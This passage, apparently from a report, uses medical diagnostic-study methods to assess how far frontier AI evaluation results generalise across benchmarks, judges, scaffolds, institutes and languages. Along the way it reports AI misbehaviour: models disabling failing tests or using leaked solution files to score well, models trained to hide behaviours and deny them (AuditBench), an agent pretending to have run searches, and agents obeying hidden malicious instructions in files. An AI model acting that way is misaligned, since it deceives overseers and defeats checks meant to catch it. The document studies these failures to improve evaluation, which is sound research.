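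An evaluator who knows the right mix can reweight the results, as medical researchers do for differences in case mix. But visits to doctors may be the wrong target, since people ask chatbots and doctors different things. Rajkomar and colleagues also did not test whether models do worse on the neglected topics. They argue that the benchmarks provide hardly any evidence either way, and some topics have too few questions to reweight. The newer benchmarks, built around conversations and data from wearable devices, included only nine questions involving suicidal thoughts.

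It is also hard to say what makes two questions similar. In the GPQA-Diamond results, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. New questions that experts consider equivalent to the originals may therefore be easier or harder for a model.

Even with a perfect random sample, the interval for generalised accuracy describes only average performance in one population of questions. A range for the next benchmark, comparable to a medical prediction interval for the next hospital, would require results from several benchmarks and an estimate of how much they differ.

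### From a score to an ability

A claim about an ability raises a further problem, because nobody can draw a random sample of "reasoning". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

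In their example, a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Inferring that it would also do well on the linear algebra textbook is a fairly small step, since both call for some of the same techniques. It is a much larger step to infer that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested. They also warn against discarding a test because it does not support the larger claim, since it may still support the smaller one.

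Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break the larger step into three inferences, each with its own conditions:

1. From the score to expected performance on data of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the model, randomly drawn and plentiful.
2. From there to performance on other benchmarks for the same task. Results must hold up when the data and the exact problem change, and must remain informative under other ways of scoring.
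3. From those benchmarks to the task in general. The problems, data and scoring must capture what the task involves.

AI 800-3 deals with the first of these. Freiesleben and Zezulka test the whole chain on ImageNet, a photograph collection long used to measure progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also largely held on other image benchmarks, even where scores fell sharply. ImageNet could therefore support a claim that one model recognised images better than another, but not a claim about how often either would be right elsewhere.

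By that standard, Anthropic's comparison of its models' cyber capabilities is the safer kind of claim. A regulator deciding whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous needs an absolute measure of its capability, and the ImageNet evidence gives less reason to trust absolute measures. Rankings are not always stable either. In a 2017 competition to predict children's life outcomes, the top-ranked model for school grades changed more than half the time when the test data were resampled.

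For abilities such as legal reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others. Without one, evaluators cannot tell whether a test misses part of the ability or rewards something irrelevant. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, illustrates the second problem. Its creators present it as a probe of informal reasoning, but doing well also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but are more cautious about extending the results to logical reasoning.

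Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4 percent presented evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Although 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that developers now use. Reviewers who read the same papers also agreed only moderately.

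Evaluators can test a claim about a model's abilities by checking whether it predicts results on tests that were not used to make the claim. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated abilities from a large set of public benchmark results. A standard method from psychology mostly recovered the size of each model, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns's alternative treats size as one influence on ability and allows for error in each score. It predicted performance on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than a rival method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to a model's size. This is evidence that the estimated abilities do more than summarise particular scores, although the tasks left out also came from benchmarks rather than from people's work.

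### External validity in the EU code of practice

European regulators have turned some of these ideas into commitments for developers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) defines three qualities that a rigorous evaluation must have. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

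| Quality | Definition | Ways to show it, among others |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, without flaws of method that could undermine them | Large enough samples; keeping test data out of training; repeating tests under different conditions and in different environments |
| External validity | Results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment | Documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is |
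| Reproducibility | Other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Independent reproduction; peer review; giving the AI Office, the EU's regulator, enough material to check the work |

Internal validity here concerns how well the evaluators did the work. It is different from internal validation in medicine, which a hospital can do well or badly.

The definition of external validity is demanding, since a good proxy has to resemble what happens outside the test, but the suggested evidence for it is much easier to provide. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in one simulated company network. It could document that the network has no human defenders, older software than most companies use and only 20 machines. The AI Office would then know how the simulation differs from a real network, but not whether the model would do better or worse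 in one. Similarly, a study can follow TRIPOD+AI by reporting such differences without showing how they affect performance.

In another part of the chapter, Samwald and colleagues do require developers to match their tests to the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model equivalent scaffolding or tools. This makes the test more like real use, which helps with claims about other configurations, but developers can meet the requirement within a single test environment. Under internal validity, the code suggests repeating tests under different conditions and in different environments, which is the closest it comes to requiring a second site. It sets no minimum number of environments and does not require a separate result from each, so a developer could average the results and never report how much they varied.

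## What plays the part of the test, the patient and the reference standard

The argument's third premise is that frontier AI evaluations have counterparts to the index test, the patient and the reference standard. These match up one way for claims about what a system can do and another way for claims that it is safe.

| Part of a medical study | Claim about ability | Claim about safety |
|---|---|---|
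| Index test | The AI system | The evaluation |
| Patients | Tasks | AI systems |
| Condition sought | A feature of the task, such as a flaw in a program | Dangerous behaviour in use |
| Reference standard | The known answer, or a check of the work | What the system goes on to do |
| Sample size | Number of tasks | Number of systems |

For a claim about ability, the AI system takes the place of the blood test. Suppose a system reads 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain a security flaw. If it flags 80 of the flawed programs and 90 of the sound ones, its results fill the same two-by-two table as the blood test's. The analogy is weaker when the task is to write a program, because there is no condition to detect and so no false alarms, which leaves only the share of tasks done correctly. But evaluators can still collect as many tasks as their resources allow, and a harder mix of tasks lowers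 the score just as a harder mix of clots did.

A safety claim depends on the evaluation's accuracy, so the evaluation corresponds to the diagnostic test and each AI system to a patient. A developer that runs 1,000 test scenarios on one model has examined one patient thoroughly. The developer learns how that model behaves in those scenarios, but not how often the evaluation would miss a dangerous system. Measuring that would require running the evaluation on many systems already known to be dangerous.

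### Nine out of ten

If an evaluation flags nine of ten dangerous systems, its estimated sensitivity is 90 percent. With ten systems, though, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent, so the evaluation might miss almost half of dangerous systems or hardly any. Reducing the margin of error to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 140 dangerous systems.

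Even ten such systems are not available. The interval is valid only if the systems are independent, but a few companies build most frontier models, and successive versions share training data and methods. A developer that knew its system was dangerous would also have good reason to repair or withhold it.

Researchers therefore make their own patients by planting a bad behaviour in an ordinary model. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes test conversations for a chosen behaviour, runs them and scores the results. The researchers instructed two Claude models to show ten quirks, such as flattery or steering users towards emotional attachment, and compared each version with the same model without the instruction. The tool told them apart for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the researchers found the ordinary model showed about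 as often, so there was little difference to detect.

That is a good result for the tool, but it does not establish a sensitivity of 90 percent for dangerous systems, because all ten patients were versions of two models and their condition was an instruction somebody had typed in. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows how common a given behaviour is in the models being tested.

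A larger collection of models shows how much the result depends on the way researchers plant the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An investigating AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what it was hiding. The agent succeeded in about half of its attempts on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in just over a fifth on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

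As in the diagnostic studies that worried STARD's founders, the cases may be too clear-cut. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Their main results also come from a single base model, and all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The agent ran on a small model that its developer has since replaced, and a stronger one might find more. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a dangerous frontier system.

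### What a positive result means

Even if an evaluation were known to have a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the meaning of a result would still depend on how common the condition is, as with the blood test. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 systems.

| | 1% of systems are dangerous | 20% of systems are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged | 18 | 360 |
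| Safe but flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Dangerous but cleared | 2 | 40 |
| Safe and cleared | 1,881 | 1,520 |
| Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | 15% | 82% |
| Chance that a cleared system is dangerous | 0.1% | 2.6% |

If only 1 percent of systems are dangerous, a regulator that banned every flagged system would ban more than five safe ones for each dangerous one. If a second evaluation were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, a system that failed both would have a 77 percent chance of being dangerous. But two evaluations that use the same LLM judge may well make the same mistakes.

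The bottom row matters most for a safety certificate. At a prevalence of 20 percent, one in 39 cleared systems is dangerous. That share would be about one in ten if the evaluation's sensitivity were 56 percent, the lower limit from the ten-system example.

There is no good estimate of the prevalence, which would depend on which systems evaluators chose to test. Sensitivity and specificity may also change with prevalence, much as the blood test's sensitivity changed with the case mix. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes pooled results in which specificity fell by up to half a percentage point for each one-point rise in prevalence. If specificity fell at that rate as prevalence rose from 1 to 20 percent, the specificity in the table would drop from 95 to 85.5 percent. At 20 percent prevalence, the chance that a flagged system is dangerous would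 then be 61 percent instead of 82 percent.

### Who marks the work

Both mappings need a reference standard, and some tasks have a good one. If a system writes a program, evaluators can check whether it passes a set of tests. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes score well by disabling the tests they are failing or by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can catch much of this by reading the record of what the model did.

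Open-ended work has no such check. Experts can mark it, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge. The network advises them to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. Its members had seen the need for this in their third joint testing exercise, in 2025, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes.

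Singapore led one part of the exercise, which concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents, meaning they could use software tools, though the tools here were simulated. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that either led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction or were vague enough that it could mistakenly send private data to the wrong person. Each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Human annotators and two LLM judges marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

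| | Judge C (large, closed) | Judge D (smaller, open) |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement with humans | about 23% | about 28% |
| Lowest and highest, by language | 15% and 36% | 23% and 41% |

The averages come from *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, which concludes that LLM judges "cannot currently reliably replace human evaluators" for this kind of work. The humans passed about 35 percent of all attempts, so a judge that marked every attempt as a fail without reading it would have disagreed with them at least that often. The two judges did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

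In most languages the judges were too lenient. In one case, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When other agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, humans failed them for partly complying, but some judges passed them because they had not finished. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the humans. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

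The human marks were an imperfect reference standard. Annotators differed over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Different institutes marked different languages, so some of the variation between languages may come from the annotators. Seah and colleagues left out attempts that humans found impossible to classify, which probably makes the judges look better. The organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing annotators, but they also describe the verdicts as available for reference. Any annotator who consulted them may have disagreed with the judges less often. Each agent attempted each task only once, and both agents and judges are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but a judge's errors still need to be measured on the task and in the language at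 hand.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can allow for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge is treated as a diagnostic test in its own right. Its sensitivity is the share of good attempts that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad attempts that it fails. The passes it awards are then a mixture of deserved and undeserved ones:

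observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a lenient judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 75 percent, and an agent deserves to pass 35 percent of its tasks. The judge passes 47.75 percent of them. The correction recovers the true pass rate of (0.4775 − 0.25) ÷ 0.65, or 35 percent.

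Evaluators have to estimate the two error rates from a sample labelled by humans. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports them well. It used an AI judge to decide whether points made by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The judge agreed with the human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper used these figures to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs, and included the uncertainty from the small sample in its confidence intervals.

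*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines two weaknesses of the correction. One is that it becomes unstable when the judge is poor. For a judge with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 50 percent, the correction divides by only 0.1, so a 2-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one. Two small judges in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) were about that poor. They agreed with humans little more than would be expected by chance, and overestimated the rate of dangerous answers roughly threefold.

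The other weakness is more serious when comparing systems. Reusing one set of error rates assumes that the judge errs equally often on every system. Suppose a second agent also deserves to pass 35 percent of its tasks but explains its actions more persuasively, so the judge's specificity on its work is 65 percent instead of 75. The judge passes 54.25 percent of its attempts. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives 45 percent, so the second agent wrongly appears ten points better than the first. To avoid this, a certifying body would need fresh human marks for each new system.

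### How medicine manages without a perfect standard

Doctors have the same difficulty. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) states that most conditions have no single error-free test. Medical researchers usually respond by blinding the people who decide the diagnosis, convening a panel or waiting to see what happens to the patient.

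Blinding is the easiest of these to copy. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of blocked and over-open ear tubes, split six experts into two panels and withheld from them the results of the tests under study, except for one that clinics already used routinely. Both panels also diagnosed the same 20 patients, to check how far they agreed. AI evaluators can hide a judge's verdict and the name of the system from their annotators.

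It is harder to blind an LLM judge to outputs from its own model family. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI, and acknowledged that the judge might favour OpenAI models. A different judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the check could not exclude a bias that both judges shared.

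Panels suit conditions that doctors can define only loosely, and much open-ended AI work is also hard to define precisely. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, a panel of three experts assessed 11 descriptions of patients with suspected brain diseases such as dementia. Average consensus rose from 52 percent before they met to 94 percent afterwards, but their confidence in the diagnoses, initially 85 percent, did not rise. Some of the new agreement may have come from politeness or persuasion. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists the influence of "strong personalities" among the weaknesses of panels. Evaluators who use a panel should therefore publish the members' separate first verdicts as well as the final one.

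Follow-up adds evidence that nobody had at the time of the test. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* is about fainting, which has no independent reference standard. The researchers followed patients for a year and accepted a diagnosis if the first doctor, the research doctor and the later evidence all pointed to it. Three specialists reviewed the remaining cases.

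Follow-up has to include the patients whom the test cleared. *Symptom checkers*, a review of studies of programs that tell people how urgently they need care, reports that none of the studies investigated even a random sample of the people classed as low priority. Such studies can't show how many serious illnesses the programs missed. Similarly, an AI developer that investigates only the conversations its monitors flag can't tell how many problems the monitors missed.

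### Following a system after release

The closest AI counterpart to medical follow-up is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a new, unreleased model write its own. An LLM grader counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After the release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model.

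For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after the model went on sale but before they looked at the outcomes. The rate of 11 kinds of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for eight of these the forecast was closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change. Over all 20 kinds, the forecasts did not beat that assumption on the measure chosen in advance. The worst forecast was for the model using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

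An evaluation that can fail this visibly is a real advance, because readers learn how far to trust the next forecast. But the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses a subtle kind of deception both before and after release, the two figures agree despite the error. Having people grade a random sample of the real conversations would help to expose such errors.

Outsiders can do some of this without private data. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and predicted many ordinary failures reasonably well. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest, so an independent certifying body relying on public data would be least accurate where agents can do the most damage.

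Neither version can reliably capture rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 percent chance of containing one. Some harms, such as an AI system helping to start an epidemic, are also too serious to allow for the sake of a reference standard. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as whether a model gives dangerous advice in a staged scenario, and they cannot check how well these predict the harm itself.

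A doctor can confirm a clot on a scan before treating it. But if an evaluation flags an AI system and the developer retrains or withholds it, nobody finds out what the original would have done, or whether the warning was right. Follow-up then covers only the cleared systems, so it can reveal missed dangers but not false alarms.

The third premise therefore holds for claims about ability, provided that someone can check the work or has measured the judge's errors on that system. For safety claims, the counterparts exist in principle, but there are too few patients and, for the worst harms, no reference standard. An evaluator can truthfully report the share of planted behaviours that a method found in named models, but cannot yet estimate the share of dangerous systems that the method would catch.

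## What could count as a separate site for a frontier AI system

Testing a diagnostic program at a second hospital changes the patients, equipment, staff and records all at once, and a program that still works there works despite all of these changes. The argument's fourth premise is that frontier AI evaluations have counterparts to such sites. However, the parts of an AI evaluation usually come from different places. One group writes the tasks, another builds the scaffold, an evaluating institution runs the test, and the people who will use the system often take no part. An evaluator can change any one of these and keep the rest the same.

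Medical researchers already separate some of these differences. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* lists temporal transferability (to later periods), geographic (to other places), methodological (to other ways of measuring) and domain (to other kinds of patient or care). Moving a model to a new hospital usually tests several of these at once. An AI evaluator has to choose what to vary, and that choice determines which generalisation claim the result can support.

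| What the evaluator changes | Nearest counterpart in medicine | Claim that a good result could support |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating institution | Research team | The score does not depend on who ran the test |
| Source of tasks | Patients | The ability extends to other tasks |
| Scaffold | Equipment | The model also does well in other software |
| Language | Part of the case mix | Users of that language get similar results |
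| Deploying organisation | Whole hospital | The system works in other organisations' daily use |

### Five institutes and one benchmark

Suppose institutes in five countries run the same public benchmark on the same model, with the same interface, settings and marking, and get scores of 79, 80, 80, 80 and 81 percent. The institutes have different staff, but this is like five research teams putting the same 1,000 blood samples through the same machine.

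If the small differences are all due to chance, the formula for the next hospital gives a prediction interval of about 79 to 81 percent. That is a fair forecast for a sixth institute that repeats the exercise, but not for new tasks or users. None of the five institutes varied the tasks or users, so they replicated a measurement without adding a site. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* makes the same distinction in medicine: a test on very similar patients checks only reproducibility, while a test on related but different patients checks transportability.

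Replication is still useful for finding mistakes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had its American, British and Singaporean members test one open model on GSM8K, and their first scores differed by more than five points. The teams compared code and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and limited their length. After debugging, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. The part of the gap that debugging removed was therefore not a real difference between sites.

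Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, where the team had spent more time improving its prompts. The gap was real, but it came from testing different configurations on the same questions.

Published results rarely include enough detail for even this much investigation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 results from eight organisations on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Shared methods would help, and in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI expects the network's new guidance to make evaluations more comparable. But as two institutions' methods become more alike, the second institution's results can provide less evidence about other conditions.

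### Tasks from another source

New tasks are the closest counterpart to new patients. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks for AI agents, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It estimated reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For ranking models across diverse tasks, the projected reliability was 0.44 with a single benchmark and 0.75 with the same number of tasks spread over all nine, much as spreading patients over more hospitals narrowed the prediction interval.

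They also compared their rankings with four benchmarks that they had left out of the analysis. On average, their estimates put about 89 percent of model pairs in the same order as the outside benchmark, compared with about 73 percent for a simple average of scores. This resembles developing a prediction model at nine hospitals and testing it at four others. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and because the check concerned rankings, it does not give a range for a model's score on a fifth outside benchmark.

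### The same model in another scaffold

Whether a second scaffold counts as a separate site depends on the claim being certified. If the certificate covers one system configuration, which includes the scaffold, then a new scaffold makes a different product, like a rival manufacturer's blood test. A second scaffold does count as a site when the claim is about the model itself, because many companies will put the model into their own scaffolds and the result should hold in those too.

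The two claims can differ greatly in reliability. On the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of rankings of complete systems at 0.935 to 0.994, but that of rankings of the underlying models at only 0.148 to 0.841. For models on one benchmark, they calculate it as follows:

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT ÷ t + MS ÷ s + R ÷ (t × s))

M is the variance between models. MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and MS how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. R is the remaining variation, t the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. If M and MT are 1, MS is 0.5 and R is 3.3, reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds is 0.77. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.80, but adding four scaffolds instead would raise it to 0.90. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10 to reliability on any benchmark.

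Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the same model scored very differently in different scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three models in three scaffolds, which mostly found small differences. All the tests in the table ask an agent to resolve real issues from public software projects.

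| Test | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |

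In the older results on SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. Changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference to the score of Claude Opus 4.5 alone. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that, on the SWE-bench leaderboard, scores for the same model in different scaffolds had a median range of 15.6 points, against 5.4 points for repeat entries of the same model and scaffold. But different teams submitted these entries, and a team with a better scaffold may also have put more work into everything else.

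Dan and colleagues avoided that problem by running every combination on the same 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. Newer models may depend less on their scaffolds, since Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports the largest effects in weaker models. Scores close to 100 percent also leave little room for differences. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, still lost 7.5 points in its worst scaffold. Token use varied more than scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (small units of text) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

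Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a new scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, but the test had only 15 customer-service tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Chance variation between single attempts was 13.3 points, or two tasks. With results this uneven, a certifying body could not apply a standard allowance for a new scaffold and would have to measure the effect for the model and work in question.

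Conditions outside the scaffold, such as computing resources, can also affect scores. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources. Scores were six points higher with the most generous allowance than with the least generous. Part of the gain came from preventing crashes unrelated to the agent's ability, but the largest allowances also let agents solve additional problems. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0.

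The wording of a request can also determine whether an agent succeeds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents often cope with server faults but fail when someone phrases the same request differently. Evaluators who fix the wording and the resources get a cleaner comparison between models, but users will vary both.

### Another language or another organisation

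Testing a model in another language supports a claim about how it performs for people who speak that language. In the 2024 pilot, the American institute tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The questions came from versions of the same benchmark, so the comparison shows the effect of language fairly directly. It does not reflect any difference in what people in Lagos and London ask for.

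Languages are also awkward sites for a prediction interval because they are not exchangeable. One can reasonably expect a model to do worse in a language that makes up little of its training data, so results in English, French and Japanese would be a poor basis for an interval meant to cover Yoruba.

An organisation that deploys an AI system is the closest equivalent to a hospital, because it has its own users, records, tools and staff. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot that tested applications, nearly all already in use, from 17 organisations. Each organisation worked with one or two of 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot tested whole applications because the tolerable level of error depends on the use, and is lower for clinical use than for a customer-service chatbot.

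However, the 17 applications did different jobs, so the pilot was like 17 hospitals each checking its own test. External validation requires checking one test at many hospitals. The AI equivalent would be to test one configuration at several organisations that use it for the same work. Most organisations would add their own instructions and documents, as the four health systems adjusted Epic's sepsis model, so a certificate would have to list the permitted adjustments.

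### Twelve scenarios in two pipelines

The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes came closer to a two-hospital study in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) examined whether agents reveal sensitive information during routine work, with no attacker involved. Each institute designed six scenarios. In one Singapore scenario, the agent arranges a meeting with a supplier and circulates notes from the previous meeting, which mention possible legal action against that supplier. In one Korean scenario, the agent passes a customer's request to two partner companies that are entitled to different details.

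Each institute then built its own software for all 12 scenarios and ran three models ten times on each scenario, for a combined 720 runs. Singapore used simulated or locally installed tools, and its simulated user talked to the agent directly. Korea connected some scenarios to live services, including a real Slack workspace, and its agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The institutes kept these differences to see whether the same problems appeared under both sets of conditions.

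An LLM judge marked each run against a list of criteria for correctness and safety. The table gives the share of runs that met all of them.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% (10 of 60) | 15.0% (9 of 60) | 1.7 |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% (35 of 60) | 35.0% (21 of 60) | 23.3 |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% (14 of 60) | 26.7% (16 of 60) | −3.3 |
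| Korea's six | A | 21.4% (12 of 56) | 20.0% (12 of 60) | 1.4 |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% (20 of 55) | 31.7% (19 of 60) | 4.7 |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% (10 of 52) | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 0.9 |

Five of the six gaps are smaller than five points, which is encouraging. But even if every run were independent, each of these gaps would have a margin of error of about 13 to 17 points, so real differences could go undetected. Similar totals can also come from different results. On Korea's scenarios, Model C got everything correct in 65.4 percent of runs in Singapore's pipeline and 50.0 percent in Korea's, but the totals match because so many of its correct runs were unsafe.

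Model B's results on Singapore's scenarios are the exception. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 41 points for the 23.3-point gap. Because this is the largest of six gaps, an interval adjusted for six comparisons is fairer, and it runs from about 0 to 47 points. The difference is almost entirely in correctness, since Model B met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. On these scenarios, the results from both pipelines would have supported a claim that Model B handles data safely, but not the same claim about how often it completes the work.

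### Why 60 runs are not 60 patients

Both of those intervals are too simple, because the 60 runs were ten attempts at each of six scenarios. A medical researcher who examined six patients ten times each would not report a study of 60 patients. In both pipelines, Model B met every criterion in all ten attempts at the scenario about welcoming new employees, so the tenth attempt added very little to the first nine.

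If the correlation between attempts at the same scenario is 0.5, then 60 runs, made up of ten attempts at each of six scenarios, provide about as much information about new scenarios as 11 independent runs. This figure comes from a standard formula for grouped data, 60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5).

It matters whether the gap between pipelines appears in most scenarios or only a few. Singapore's pipeline recorded 14 more successes for Model B than Korea's, none of them in the scenario with the perfect scores. Suppose the other five scenarios contributed three, three, three, three and two. An interval based on the six scenario gaps would then run from about 11 to 36 points. If two scenarios had contributed seven each and the rest none, the interval would run from −15 to 61, leaving it unclear which pipeline would give higher scores on new scenarios. Both splits are invented, but they have the same total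 and number of runs.

The comparison is also uncertain because some runs were excluded. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore's pipeline cut off 4 of Model A's runs, 5 of Model B's and 8 of Model C's at its 60-step limit, and the analysis left them out. Korea's pipeline used a different limit and excluded none. If the excluded runs count as failures, Singapore's figures become 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 percent, all within two points of Korea's. If they would all have succeeded with more steps, the figures become 26.7, 41.7 and 30.0 percent, and the gaps grow to between 7 and 12 points.

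A run that hits a limit may still have produced work that passes. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time in 78 runs, but its work up to that point passed in 65 of them. A certifying body should therefore decide how to score unfinished runs before testing starts, and publish how many there were.

The two pipelines were also less independent than two hospitals, because they used the same criteria and the same language model played the user and the judge in both. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a judge favours some systems over others, adding judges reduces the resulting error but adding tasks does not. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 95.6 percent of criteria in Korea's sample and 99.3 percent in Singapore's. Even a few errors matter when a run has to meet every criterion. The 3 disagreements in Singapore's sample, out of 408 criteria,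 affected 8.3 percent of the runs checked.

### What two sites can say about a third

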